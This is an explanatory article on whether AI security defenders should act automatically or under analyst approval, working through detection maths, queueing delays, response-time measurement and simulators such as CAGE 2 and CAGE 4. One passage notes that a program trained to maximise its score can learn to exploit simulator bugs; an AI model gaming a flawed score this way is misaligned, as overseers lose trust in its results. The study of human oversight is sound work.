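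The answer depends on how the AI's scores are distributed, which takes an assumption. The simplest is that the system gives each event a single score, and that the scores of harmless events and of attacks follow two bell curves (Gaussians) of equal width. The AI's two known rates then fix the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations:

z(0.984) + z(0.857) = 2.14 + 1.07 = 3.21

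Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it, and 0.857 is 1 − 0.143. For a false-alarm rate of 0.007, the threshold must be 2.46 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. This is 0.75 standard deviations below the centre of the attack curve, so about 77% of attacks score above the threshold.

Full review catches 88.5% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, about 11 percentage points more than a higher threshold does. Review does better because the analyst's verdict adds new evidence, whereas a higher threshold only applies a stricter cutoff to a score the AI already had. A real attack is 18 times as likely as a false alarm to pass review (0.90 / 0.05).

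The single bell-curve score simplifies a system with three detectors. Rebuilding the three from the paper's published rates and raising their thresholds together gives a detection rate of roughly 0.83. That figure is higher partly because Aljumaily and colleagues make the generous assumption that AI catches 30% of the attacks each detector would otherwise miss and adds no false alarms. Adding review still gives better results, but the size of the advantage is sensitive to the AI's quality. With the single score, an AI that caught 99.6% of attacks at the original setting, instead of 98.4%, would do as well alone as with the analyst.

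Allowing the threshold to move also changes the price calculation. For equal bell curves, Aljumaily and colleagues give the cheapest threshold for an AI acting alone. Measured from the centre of the harmless curve, with D for the distance between the centres, it is:

threshold = D/2 + ln(η)/D

where η is the cost of a false alarm times the share of harmless events, divided by the cost of a miss times the share of attacks. The next table uses that threshold for the AI alone and finds the cheapest one for full review by trial. Costs are per 1,000 events at a 2% base rate, in units of one false alarm, without reading time.

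| Cost of one miss | AI alone | AI with full review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms | 66 | 53 |
| 40 false alarms | 96 | 96 |
| 68 false alarms | 125 | 155 |

When each arm uses its best threshold, the break-even ratio is about 40, well below 68. Counting reading time would lower it further. If a miss is weighted at 20, the 13 units for reading alerts would cancel the advantage of review.

### When the analyst and the AI make the same mistakes

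The values of d and f describe the analyst's accuracy on alerts the AI has already flagged. Using rates measured on unfiltered events in the model assumes that the analyst and the AI err independently. They may not, since a harmless script that looks malicious to the AI may well look malicious to a person.

When the analyst can veto the AI's alerts, shared errors have two opposite effects. If the analyst and the AI tend to recognise the same attacks, the analyst rejects fewer of the attacks that the AI flagged, so detection is better than the model predicts. If they are fooled by the same harmless events, more false alarms get through review. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) found both effects in data on two ultrasound markers. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar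 result for AI that screens mammograms before a radiologist reads them.

With a correlation of ρ between the two sets of verdicts on attacks, detection under full review becomes:

P_D d + ρ√[P_D(1 − P_D)d(1 − d)]

The false-alarm formula has the same form, with P_F and f. A plausible value for ρ comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), in which people and AI models tried to spot synthetic images in legal evidence. The correlation between a person being right about an image and a given model being right was 0.26 to 0.34. That task differs from cyber defence, and the study pooled real and fake images, so the value of 0.3 used here is only an illustration. With ρ at 0.3, the detection rate would rise slightly, from 0.885 to 0.897, and the false-alarm rate would quadruple, from 0.007 to 0.030.

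That is enough to reverse the result of the threshold comparison, as the second row of this table shows. The third row uses rates from Bono's trial, where analysts confirmed 88% of the agent's correct flags and 54% of the false ones the researchers had planted. The fourth row uses the rates of the AI agent tested in *SIR-Bench*, which caught 97.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 26.6% of harmless alerts. For analysts, it uses the midpoints of that paper's estimates (d = 0.875, f = 0.25).

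| Case | Detection with full review | False-alarm rate | Detection by the AI alone at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's values | 0.885 | 0.007 | 0.77 |
| Same, with errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.897 | 0.030 | 0.91 |
| Same AI, analysts from Bono's trial | 0.866 | 0.077 | 0.96 |
| *SIR-Bench* agent and analyst estimates | 0.85 | 0.067 | 0.85 |

Human review is clearly better in only one of the four cases. The last column still depends on the bell-curve assumption, and the third row pairs a hypothetical detector with analysts who judged phishing emails, so none of these rows can establish which arrangement is better. They do show that much of review's advantage comes from the paper's choice of f = 0.05.

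Shared errors do more harm when the analyst is looking for attacks that the AI missed. Fanshawe and colleagues give an example from patients tested for bowel cancer because they had symptoms. A first test caught 9 of 10 cancers (90%). If the two results were independent, repeating the test should have raised detection to 99%, but the second test missed the same patient and detection stayed at 90%. The example includes only ten cancers, and repeating the same test is an extreme case of a second opinion.

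An organisation can measure how often its human reviewer and its AI are wrong on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals record a clinician's verdict before the clinician sees the AI's, then count the cases where both are wrong. In their invented example, the clinician errs on 9.5% of cases and the AI on 7.5%, so both would be wrong on 0.71% if their errors were independent. The audit in the example finds 1.5%, about twice that rate. Such an audit needs many cases. Under their proposed pass mark, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Errors that start out independent may also not stay so once the clinician and the AI interact. Amoei and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which the AI's answer included all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when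 it answered second, against 3% when it answered first.

### Which alerts the analyst reviews

The model picks alerts for review at random. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would probably give worse results for a veto, although Aljumaily and colleagues expect that order to give better results. Those alerts include most of the real attacks, so the analyst has more correct detections to reject by mistake and fewer false alarms to remove.

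In the 2% example, about 20 of the roughly 160 flagged alerts are real attacks. If an analyst has time to review 40 alerts, the results depend on which 40 are chosen. A random 40 would contain about 5 attacks, and reviewing them would lose 0.5 detections and remove 33 false alarms. If the 40 highest-scoring alerts contained 15 attacks, reviewing them would lose 1.5 detections and remove 24 false alarms. If the 40 lowest-scoring alerts contained one attack, reviewing them would lose 0.1 detections and remove 37 false alarms. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first makes sense when unreviewed alerts wait, but in this model the SOC acts on them without review.

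*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds instead of one. The system acts on high scores, dismisses low ones and sends the middle to people, though the framework assumes that those people never make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for mistakes and gives a rule for a single case. If the AI is right with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c, and the reviewed answer is still wrong with probability r, then review is worthwhile when:

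q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose the reviewer's error rate, r, is 0.10 and a review takes five minutes. If a wrong decision loses an hour of work, the person should review the case whenever the AI is less than 82% sure. If it loses 100 hours, as it might for a payroll server, the cutoff rises to about 90%. It can't go higher because the AI is then more reliable than the reviewer. The rule assigns the same loss to a miss as to a false alarm, so a SOC would have to extend it to weigh the two separately.

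There is little evidence on this from working SOCs. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists two methods for choosing which alerts analysts should see, one based on the analysts' capacity and the other on their feedback. Researchers had tested both only in simulation.

### Whether the analyst's accuracy stays constant

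The model assumes that d and f stay the same however many false alarms the analyst sees. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested a similar assumption with 51 participants, recruited largely through university courses and mailing lists, who judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false in one group, and 86% were false in the other. The second group took about 40% longer, and its median precision was 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the first group.

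The base rate can explain that fall in precision without any decline in judgement. The published averages imply that participants in the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of false alarms, and those in the second about 23%. Someone with the first group's accuracy would have had a precision of about 0.31 on the second group's alarms. Average recall was lower in the second group (0.69 against 0.78), but the difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore reasonable to assume constant accuracy over this range of base rates, but not constant reading time.

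Assuming a d of 0.90 is less safe when attacks are very rare. The same paper discusses an earlier email experiment in which people missed more attacks when only about 1% of messages were malicious. In Aljumaily and colleagues' system, about 12% of flagged alerts are real at a base rate of 2%, close to the 86% group. At a base rate of 0.1%, only about one in 146 is real. If d fell from 0.90 to 0.70 at that lower base rate, the break-even ratio would drop from 1,380 to 460.

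A reviewer's accuracy can also depend on which AI they are checking. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), about 800 people judged pairs of faces selected by four face-recognition algorithms. At the higher false-positive setting, reviewers accepted noticeably more false matches from one algorithm than from the other three. An organisation that changes its detector or its threshold may therefore have to measure f again.

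### When automated action fails

The model assumes that automatic action on an unreviewed alert always works. If it works only a fraction a of the time, and actions approved by the analyst always work, detection becomes P_D[pd + (1 − p)a]. Review then raises detection when d is greater than a, so with d = 0.90 the automatic action would have to fail more than 10% of the time. If the same software carries out both kinds of action, its failures affect them equally and review loses this advantage. The model also ignores the delay while an alert waits for review.

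The calculation also treats each attack as a single event. An attack that raises three alerts gives the analyst three chances to confirm it. If the three decisions were independent, the analyst would reject all of them only once in 1,000 attacks, and the veto would add almost no missed attacks. In practice, an analyst who has dismissed the first alert as routine maintenance may well dismiss the next two for the same reason.

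## Measuring response time

Aljumaily and colleagues omit the time an alert waits for review from their model, although delay is the main complaint against human approval. Measuring this delay requires choosing when to start and stop the clock, and for a single incident those choices can change the result from one minute to several hours.

### One incident, nine response times

Suppose the attack on the accounts laptop began at 21:14 on Saturday, when its owner opened an infected attachment that left no trace in the logs. The attacker's activity first appears in the logs at 02:04 on Sunday, and the monitoring tool raises an alert at 02:14. The AI recommends isolation at 02:15. An analyst approves, and the system sends the command at 02:41. By then the attacker has found a working password and moved to a file server. The defender doesn't shut them out of the server until 03:14.

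| Clock starts at | AI's decision (02:15) | Command sent (02:41) | Attack stopped (03:14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion (21:14) | 5 h 1 min | 5 h 27 min | 6 h |
| First log entry (02:04) | 11 min | 37 min | 70 min |
| Alert (02:14) | 1 min | 27 min | 60 min |

Only the last column shows time to contain, because isolating the laptop did not stop the attack. The starting point also affects how much the approval step seems to matter. Removing the 26 minutes between the AI's decision and the command would cut the time from alert to command by 96%, but the time from intrusion to command by only 8%.

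Published response times often cover only part of the response. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that recommends containment actions to an analyst. Its abstract gives a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle of detection, investigation, recommendation and human approval, but the paper's breakdown ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. The total consists of 2.3 seconds to trigger an alert, 0.2 seconds to analyse the network and check the evidence, and 3.8 seconds for a language model to write the explanation. If the analyst then took five minutes to approve the recommendation, the published figure would cover 2% of the full cycle.

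The 2.3 seconds mostly reflect how fast the test supplied events. The system raises an alert when one machine makes 25 logins within ten seconds, and at the test's rate of ten events a second, 25 took about 2.4 seconds to arrive. An attacker who tried two passwords a second would never trigger the alert.

Starting the clock late has a similar effect. *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (2026), which tests software for protecting university records, reports an average response time of 0.143 milliseconds for critical threats. The timing starts after the software has computed a risk score and ends when a prototype on one machine has updated its records and queued a notification. The data were synthetic, and two of the researchers run the company that plans to sell the system.

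Barnes counts the steps an AI takes before its first containment. Converting that count into minutes requires knowing how long each step lasted.

### Computing, waiting and review

The 27 minutes from alert to command might consist of one minute of computing time, while the AI analyses the alert; 21 minutes of waiting time, while the request sits in the analyst's queue; and five minutes of review time, while the analyst checks the evidence and approves the request. A faster AI could then save at most one minute. A clearer summary of the evidence might shorten the review, and a second analyst would mainly shorten the wait.

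Industry averages rarely allow this breakdown. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in SOCs, notes that they mostly measure elapsed time rather than analysts' effort, and aren't divided by task. It assumes that triage takes 20% of the effort on an alert, analysis 50% and documentation 30%. If that is roughly right, an analyst who spends five minutes on an alert might reach a decision after three and a half minutes, then spend the rest on documentation before starting the next alert.

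Software also adds delay when it processes data in batches. Canale released the same alerts immediately, every five minutes or every hour. The median time to detect an attack was 3 seconds with immediate release, 260 seconds with five-minute batches and 39 minutes with hourly batches, although the detector found the same share of attacks each time. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) ran language models on five-minute blocks of log data, and the slowest model needed less than two minutes per block. A log entry at the start of a block could therefore wait longer for the analysis to begin than the analysis itself took. According to the paper, human decisions and approvals would probably still take up most of the total response time.

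### Why a busy reviewer is so slow

Waiting time rises much faster than workload. In the simplest model, one reviewer takes alerts in the order they arrive. Alerts arrive at random, λ per hour on average, and the reviewer can handle μ per hour. Review times vary, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is then:

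W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The table applies this to a reviewer who handles 12 alerts an hour, or one every five minutes.

| Alerts arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average total time | Alerts finished within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 min | 63% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 min | 39% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 min | 15% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 min | 8% |
| 12 | 100% | grows without limit | – |

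At 12 alerts an hour, the reviewer is just fast enough on average but can't make up the time lost in quiet spells, so the backlog keeps growing. The same happens in the full-review case of Aljumaily and colleagues' model, where the analysts' capacity equals the rate at which flagged alerts arrive.

A study that assumes approval always takes ten minutes would be accurate at 6 alerts an hour but would underestimate the time by 50 minutes at 11. It would also miss the delay that lowering the AI's threshold can cause. If a lower threshold raises the number of alerts from 6 to 11 an hour, the average response takes six times as long.

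The wait also depends on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to people who check AI output:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. At 11 alerts an hour, the average wait is 27.5 minutes if every review takes exactly five minutes (c² = 0), 55 minutes in the simple model (c² = 1), and 137.5 minutes if c² is 4.

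An AI assistant can reduce the work per alert and still lengthen the queue. Suppose 6 alerts arrive an hour and an analyst without AI spends five minutes on each, so the average wait is 2.5 minutes. With an AI summary, 19 alerts in 20 take one minute, but the other contains an AI error that takes an extra hour to fix. The average work per alert falls from five minutes to four, but the average wait rises to almost 16 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that it is rational for an overloaded reviewer to check fewer of the AI's outputs, so a short approval time may reflect less checking.

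Alerts also tend to arrive in bursts, which the simple formula does not account for. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that surges cause more serious failures than the usual volume of alerts. If 30 alerts arrive at once and a single reviewer spends five minutes on each, the last one waits nearly two and a half hours. A SOC can review the most severe alerts first, but the others then wait longer.

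Delays like these make the median alone a poor summary. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) studied 1,672 resolved issues in Apache software projects and found that the mean resolution time was 10.7 times the median. Fixing software differs from reviewing alerts, but in both, work waits for a limited number of people.

Automated systems can also fall behind, though at much higher loads. When events arrived at 10,000 times their normal speed, 99% of the delays in one of Canale's detectors were about 10 seconds or less. At 30,000 times normal speed, the 99th-percentile delay was 4.7 hours.

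### Canale's trial of automatic containment

Canale also compared human and automatic containment, using the simulator built for measuring recall within a false-alarm budget. The simulator imitates infrastructure that Google has described in public papers. The simulated company's 200 staff use 343 devices, its 23 services run on 166 machines, and 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, including stolen accounts, unreviewed software and bulk copying of user data. The simulation also includes harmless events that resemble attacks, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

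The containment trial used a two-day run with late log deliveries, a product launch, a staff reorganisation and a holiday. After a 12-hour warm-up, 73 attacks began in the remaining day and a half. The detection software raised 114 alerts, which covered 39 of the attacks, and a language model gave a verdict on each alert. Canale fed the verdicts into a response simulator with three policies:

- A person reviews every alert, after a delay drawn at random from an assumed working-hours distribution.
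- The AI isolates the machine or account at once if it is at least 80% confident that the alert is malicious. It closes alerts it judges benign and sends the rest to a person.
- A stricter version of the automatic policy requires 95% confidence.

| | Human review of every alert | Automatic containment (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 min | 8.9 min |
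| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | – | 16 |
| Wrongful automatic actions per day | – | 2 |

The strict policy took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. Over a day and a half, that is 2 wrongful actions instead of 3, too small a difference to show that the higher threshold helped.

Automatic containment stopped fewer attacks mainly because the AI closed so many alerts. The daily figures imply about 24 automatic actions and 9 human reviews in total, so the AI closed roughly 81 of the 114 alerts. Canale doesn't name the model that produced these verdicts, but the totals match Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite on the same run. That model left 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert, so at most 22 could still be contained.

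The trial therefore changed both who approves an isolation and who closes an alert. An AI that isolated machines when it was confident, but passed every other alert to a person, might keep much of the speed without missing those attacks. It would need about 60 human reviews a day instead of 6. Canale did not test this arrangement.

The AI may take several actions in response to one attack, because an attack can touch several machines and accounts and the AI might isolate each one separately. The share of wrongful actions, 2 in 16, would be much higher at a realistic, lower rate of attacks, since this run had about 49 a day.

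The human results rest on assumptions too. Canale describes a delay for the reviewers but no error rate. If they rejected 10% of real attacks, as in Aljumaily and colleagues' model, they would contain about 29 attacks instead of 32. They would have to reject nearly half to do as badly as the automatic policy, so assuming error-free review probably doesn't explain the gap.

The 28.7-minute figure is less reliable because it comes from a distribution whose parameters Canale doesn't report, rather than from observations of analysts. If one analyst spent five minutes on each alert, the simple queue formula would give an average response time of 24 minutes for 76 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and an hour for 88 alerts. Canale also doesn't state when the measurement of containment time starts. The language models in the study answered in roughly one to six seconds, so the automatic policy's 8.9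 minutes probably include the time taken to detect the attack.

Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. The wrongful actions support limiting it in this way, but the lower number of contained attacks is mostly a reason to restrict which alerts the AI may close.

### Fresh runs and unfamiliar attacks

Canale tested such a restriction in a separate detection system. A fixed rule sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 can close the others only if it is at least 90% confident that they are benign. Across three simulated runs, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks (61%), and Gemini 4 dismissed none of them. In three new runs, generated after Canale had finalised the design, Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of the 128 attacks the system detected, which left 57% of all attacks detected and not dismissed.

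Unfamiliar types of attack caused a much larger loss. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 of the 26 types. In the original three runs, the system caught 113 of 128 attacks of those types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the other ten (17%). No response policy relying on this system's detections could therefore have contained more than 17% of the unfamiliar attacks. In the fresh runs, before the AI closed anything, the system detected 84% of familiar attacks and 19% of unfamiliar ones.

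### Counting the attacks that nobody stopped

In the containment trial, the automatic policy contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, and human review contained 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. The medians cover only contained attacks, and the two sets differ, so they don't show how much faster automation would be on the same attack. The AI acted only when it was confident, so its 17 may have been easier. Failing more often can also shorten a policy's median, as would have happened if the automatic policy had missed the slower half of its 17 attacks.

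The same problem can arise in tests without human reviewers. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) used 18 simulated attacks to test AI agents that could block network connections. The agents contained 13 of the attacks. Four of the five failures occurred because the system rejected the AI's report for being in the wrong format, and the fifth because the AI decided not to act. An average response time for the 13 successes would leave out these failures. The paper records the reason for each one, because a badly formatted report and a decision not to act need different fixes.

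A fairer comparison uses the share of all attacks contained by each deadline:

C(t) = attacks contained within t minutes / all attacks

C(t) is the share of attacks contained by time t, and its denominator includes attacks that are never contained. Plotted against time, it forms a cumulative containment curve, which rises and then levels off at the share of attacks the policy ever contains. The curve levels off at 44% for Canale's human policy and 23% for the automatic one. Neither policy has a median time to contain when all 73 attacks are counted, because neither contains half of them.

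The published medians give one point on each curve and little information about the rest. The automatic policy had contained 9 attacks by 8.9 minutes, and human review had contained 16 by 28.7 minutes. Some or all of those 16 could have been contained before 8.9 minutes, so automation may not have been ahead even at that point.

An assumed shape can show how the curves might cross. If containment times follow an exponential distribution with median m, and a policy eventually contains a share p of all attacks, then:

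C(t) = p(1 − 2^(−t/m))

| Deadline | Human review | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 5% | 8% |
| 10 min | 9% | 13% |
| 25 min | 20% | 20% |
| 60 min | 34% | 23% |
| No deadline | 44% | 23% |

On this assumption, automation leads for the first 25 minutes, and human review leads after that. The actual changeover could come at quite a different time, particularly if alerts raised at night wait until morning. The last row does not depend on the assumed shape.

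A study that measures these curves directly also has to allow for attacks that begin near its end. If an attack starts ten minutes before a simulation stops, there is no way to tell whether the policy would have contained it within an hour. The 60-minute point on each curve should therefore include only attacks that began at least 60 minutes before the end.

### How fast the attacker moves

The right deadline depends on how quickly the attacker can do damage. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* describes an attack whose core took 60 seconds, and notes that ransomware can finish encrypting files in under five minutes, while other intruders take days to spread through a network. With the assumed curves, automation contains slightly more of the five-minute attacks than human review does, but both policies miss more than 90% of them. When the attacker takes days, human review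 contains nearly twice as many attacks as automation.

The paper recommends comparing the AI's analysis time with the time taken by the rest of the response, rather than with the attacker's speed. That comparison can show whether a faster model is worth buying. But an organisation choosing between human approval and automation needs to compare the total response time with the attacker's speed.

Most organisations face a mixture of fast and slow attacks. Suppose the fast ones do their damage in five minutes and the slow ones take days. With the assumed curves, automation would stop more attacks overall only if at least about 89% of them were fast. If half were fast, automation would prevent more damage only if a fast attack did at least eight times as much damage as a slow one, before counting any harm from wrongful isolations. These thresholds would be much lower for an AI that mistakenly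 closed fewer real attacks.

The deadline set by the attack and the defender's response time also have to be measured from the same event. If ransomware finishes five minutes after it launches, and the detector takes four minutes to raise an alert, a defender who contains it two minutes after the alert is a minute too late.

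## Attack scenarios and test environments

With Canale's figures, the mix of fast and slow attacks determined which policy prevented more damage. The mix of familiar and unfamiliar attacks, which the test's designers choose, can matter as much.

### How the mix of attacks decides the result

Suppose, in an invented example, that an organisation tests two arrangements on routine attacks, which follow well-known patterns, and on novel ones, which don't.

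| | Routine attacks contained | Novel attacks contained | Overall, 90% routine and 10% novel | Overall, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated defence | 90% | 30% | 84% | 60% |
| Supervised defence | 80% | 60% | 78% | 70% |

Automation is 10 points better than supervision on routine attacks and 30 points worse on novel ones, so the overall result depends on the mix of attacks. Automation leads by 6 points when 10% of attacks are novel and trails by 10 when 50% are. The two are level when novel attacks make up 10 / (10 + 30) = 25% of the total.

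At the 90/10 mix, supervision prevents more damage overall if a novel attack does more than three times as much damage as a routine one.

A test that copies the real mix of attacks is weak because it may include too few novel ones. If only 10 of 100 test attacks are novel, automation would contain 3 of them and supervision 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is better to test many familiar and many novel attacks and report the results separately, so that each organisation can apply its own mix. Results for the two types can also differ by more than in this example, as they did for Canale's detector.

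### Four kinds of test bed

The test bed also limits what each arm can do. Researchers use four main kinds.

| Test bed | What the AI can do | What a person can do | What waiting for approval costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulator | Choose from a fixed list of actions, after thousands of practice games | Play the same game, without the usual tools | Nothing, unless the rules add a delay |
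| Replayed logs | Search the records and give verdicts | The same, with the same evidence | Nothing, because the attack is over |
| Working network of virtual machines | Run commands on real software | The same, with the usual tools | Real minutes, while the attack continues |
| Live exercise | Whatever the organisers allow | Work in a team against human attackers | Real minutes, while the attack continues |

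An abstract simulator represents the network as a list of machines and their states. It runs fast enough to train an AI, but it gives a person little chance to use the skills of the job, such as reading logs or calling a colleague about a strange login.

Replayed logs are good for comparing people and AI at triage and investigation because both can receive identical evidence. They can't test containment, because the recorded events stay the same whether or not a machine is isolated.

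A network of virtual machines, often called a cyber range, runs real operating systems and real attacks. Isolating the wrong server there causes an outage, and the attacker can keep working while the defender waits. Of the three repeatable kinds of test environment, it is the best suited to comparing human approval with automation, but each run can take hours.

Live exercises come closest to real work. Rahmat's *Singapore hosts UK-led cyber-defence exercise for first time* describes Defence Cyber Marvel, a week-long exercise in February 2026 with 36 teams and more than 2,500 people. Roke's *Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 Report* (2026) lists AI-enabled threat detection among its themes. But teams differ in skill, human attackers may treat each team differently, and organisers can't rerun the same week with the human approval step removed.

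### CAGE 2, a simulator from 2022

The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) is a series of competitions for AI defenders. TTCP, a defence research partnership, held the second, CAGE 2, from April to July 2022. Researchers have studied CAGE 2 closely, and it is simple enough to show how a simulator's rules shape its results.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a small factory network of 13 machines in three groups: ordinary users' computers, the servers that support them, and the operational machines that keep the factory running. The attacker starts with full control of one user's computer, which the defender can never take back, and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

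The defender takes one action per turn. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, break the 145 options down as 2 + (13 × 11). The two general actions are to do nothing or to scan the whole network. The other 11 apply to any one machine:

- **Analyse** looks for signs of an attacker.
- **Remove** evicts an attacker who does not yet have full control.
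- **Restore** evicts any attacker, but costs a point.
- Eight **decoy** actions set up fake services that waste the attacker's time.

Two scripted attackers test the defender. B-line starts with information about the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without that information, so it tries to take over every machine in one group before moving to the next. A third script does nothing, to test whether the defender detects that there is no threat.

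The score starts at zero and can only fall. In each turn:

score = −0.1 × (user machines lost) − (servers lost) − (1 if the defender uses Restore) − (10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server)

The count of user machines excludes the one where the attacker starts. These weights determine in advance how cautious a good defender should be. Counting only the direct penalties, restoring a server is worthwhile if it keeps the attacker out for more than one turn, while restoring a user's computer has to keep the attacker out for more than ten. An organisation that valued uptime differently would prefer a different defender.

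Two other CAGE 2 rules affect comparisons between supervision and automation. The game moves in turns, so a defender could think for an hour without giving the attacker any extra time. The scored matches also leave out the ordinary users who, in the scenario's description, cause false alerts. CAGE 2 therefore does not capture delay, the main drawback of human approval, and gives people little opportunity to stop mistaken actions, which is the main benefit of approval. People have played such scenarios in some experiments, but these two rules would affect their results as well.

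### What the CAGE 2 results depended on

Kiely and colleagues evaluated 16 of the 18 entries, running 1,000 games for each combination of attacker and game length. Most entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many practice games and learns which actions raise its score. The ranking changed with the attacker. These are the midpoints of the published intervals for two leading entries in 100-turn games:

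| Entry | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Agent 2 | −11.4 | −19.4 |

Agent 2 did better against the direct attacker, B-line, and Agent 1 did better against the thorough one. On these figures, Agent 2 has the better average only if B-line makes up more than about 54% of the attacks.

Agent 1 belonged to the class that Kiely and colleagues found most capable. In a typical design of this class, one component identifies the scripted attacker, then hands over to a defender trained against that attacker. This is a sensible way to win a competition with two known opponents, but winning is little evidence of how well the design would handle an attacker who follows neither script. Nyberg and Johnson kept B-line out of training because, they argued, a defender should not be assumed to have trained against every kind of attacker. They also found that standard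 agents needed special training for each variant of the network, even when the only change was that some machines were missing.

The simulator also had bugs. In *CybORG++* (2024), Emerson, Bates and colleagues describe errors in CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, that affected three parts of the game:

- **Actions.** The software mistook one decoy for another, and some attacks failed on machines they should have worked on.
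- **Scores.** Only certain kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty for losing a machine.
- **Observations.** On some machines, the defender was much less likely to see a break-in.

A program trained to maximise its score can learn to exploit such errors. Emerson and colleagues released a corrected version and a simplified one that runs up to 1,000 times faster. They checked the simplified version with simple scripted defenders. They did not rescore the competition entries, so the effect on the 2022 ranking is unknown.

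### CAGE 4 and a supervisor whose orders disappeared

CAGE 4 has since become the usual simulator for comparing trained defenders. It has a larger network, a team of defending agents, and simulated users whose lost work counts against the score. Actions also take time, and Restore lasts five turns.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that sending orders to an agent that is still busy can distort a test of supervision. The simulator discards these orders without an error message, but the team still loses a point if the order was a Restore.

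They measured the effect using a scripted supervisor in place of a person. The script had access to which machines the attacker actually controlled, and it ordered the responsible agent to restore them. The table shows how much the supervisor changed the scores of two existing AI defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, over 100 games each, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Defender | Score without supervisor | Change if orders go out at once | Change if orders wait until the agent is free |
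|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.3 | −12.8 (−27.1 to 1.3) | +12.5 (0.1 to 25.7) |
| H-MARL | −136.4 | −24.3 (−33.5 to −14.3) | +3.3 (−6.2 to 13.8) |

When orders were delivered immediately, a supervisor with perfect information made H-MARL's score clearly worse. Restoring machines did help, but the penalties for all the supervisor's orders, including the discarded ones, outweighed the benefit. Researchers who missed this problem in an experiment with human supervisors could wrongly conclude that people make the defence worse.

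The value of supervision also depended on the attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote a more damaging attacker that used the same actions but spent more of its time disrupting services, and both defenders' losses rose about sixfold. When orders were held until agents were free, the supervisor recovered 67% of the added loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL. These gains were about 625 and 415 points per game, compared with 12.5 and 3.3 against the standard attacker.

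Small differences in CAGE 4 scores mean little. Two runs of the same defender on the same 100 games differed by up to 14.9 points, more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the leaderboard.

### Recent defensive benchmarks

Many newer tests examine language models instead of programs trained in a simulator. *SIR-Bench* covers how models investigate alerts, and *SecRespond* covers how they clean up after a break-in. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, test whether models can find an attack in raw logs. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a test bed around a commercial product that protects individual computers. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, propose SOC-bench, which would cover several SOC tasks in one incident.

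| Benchmark | Task | Size | Main result | Human or supervised arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-bench | Respond to a large ransomware attack | 5 linked tasks | None yet; a design only | People may only supervise; no comparison with AI alone |
| *SecRespond* | Investigate a copy of a hacked machine's disk and plan repairs | 10 break-ins, 23 models | No model found and fixed everything in any break-in | None reported; the comparison is with an automatic scanner |
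| *SIR-Bench* | Investigate cloud security alerts | 794 cases, one AI agent | Caught 97.1% of attacks | None on the same cases |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Find malicious events in raw logs | 106 attack procedures, 5 models | The best model flagged 3.8% of malicious events | None reported |
| Prinos and Brush's test bed | Choose settings for a security product | 8 machines, 2 AI agents, 20 attack runs | The product's own automation made most of the blocks | None reported |

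None of the five compares an AI acting alone with the same AI under supervision, so they can't show which is better. Their scores also can't be compared with each other. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, treats the figures in its own benchmark list as references within each benchmark, not as a ranking across them.

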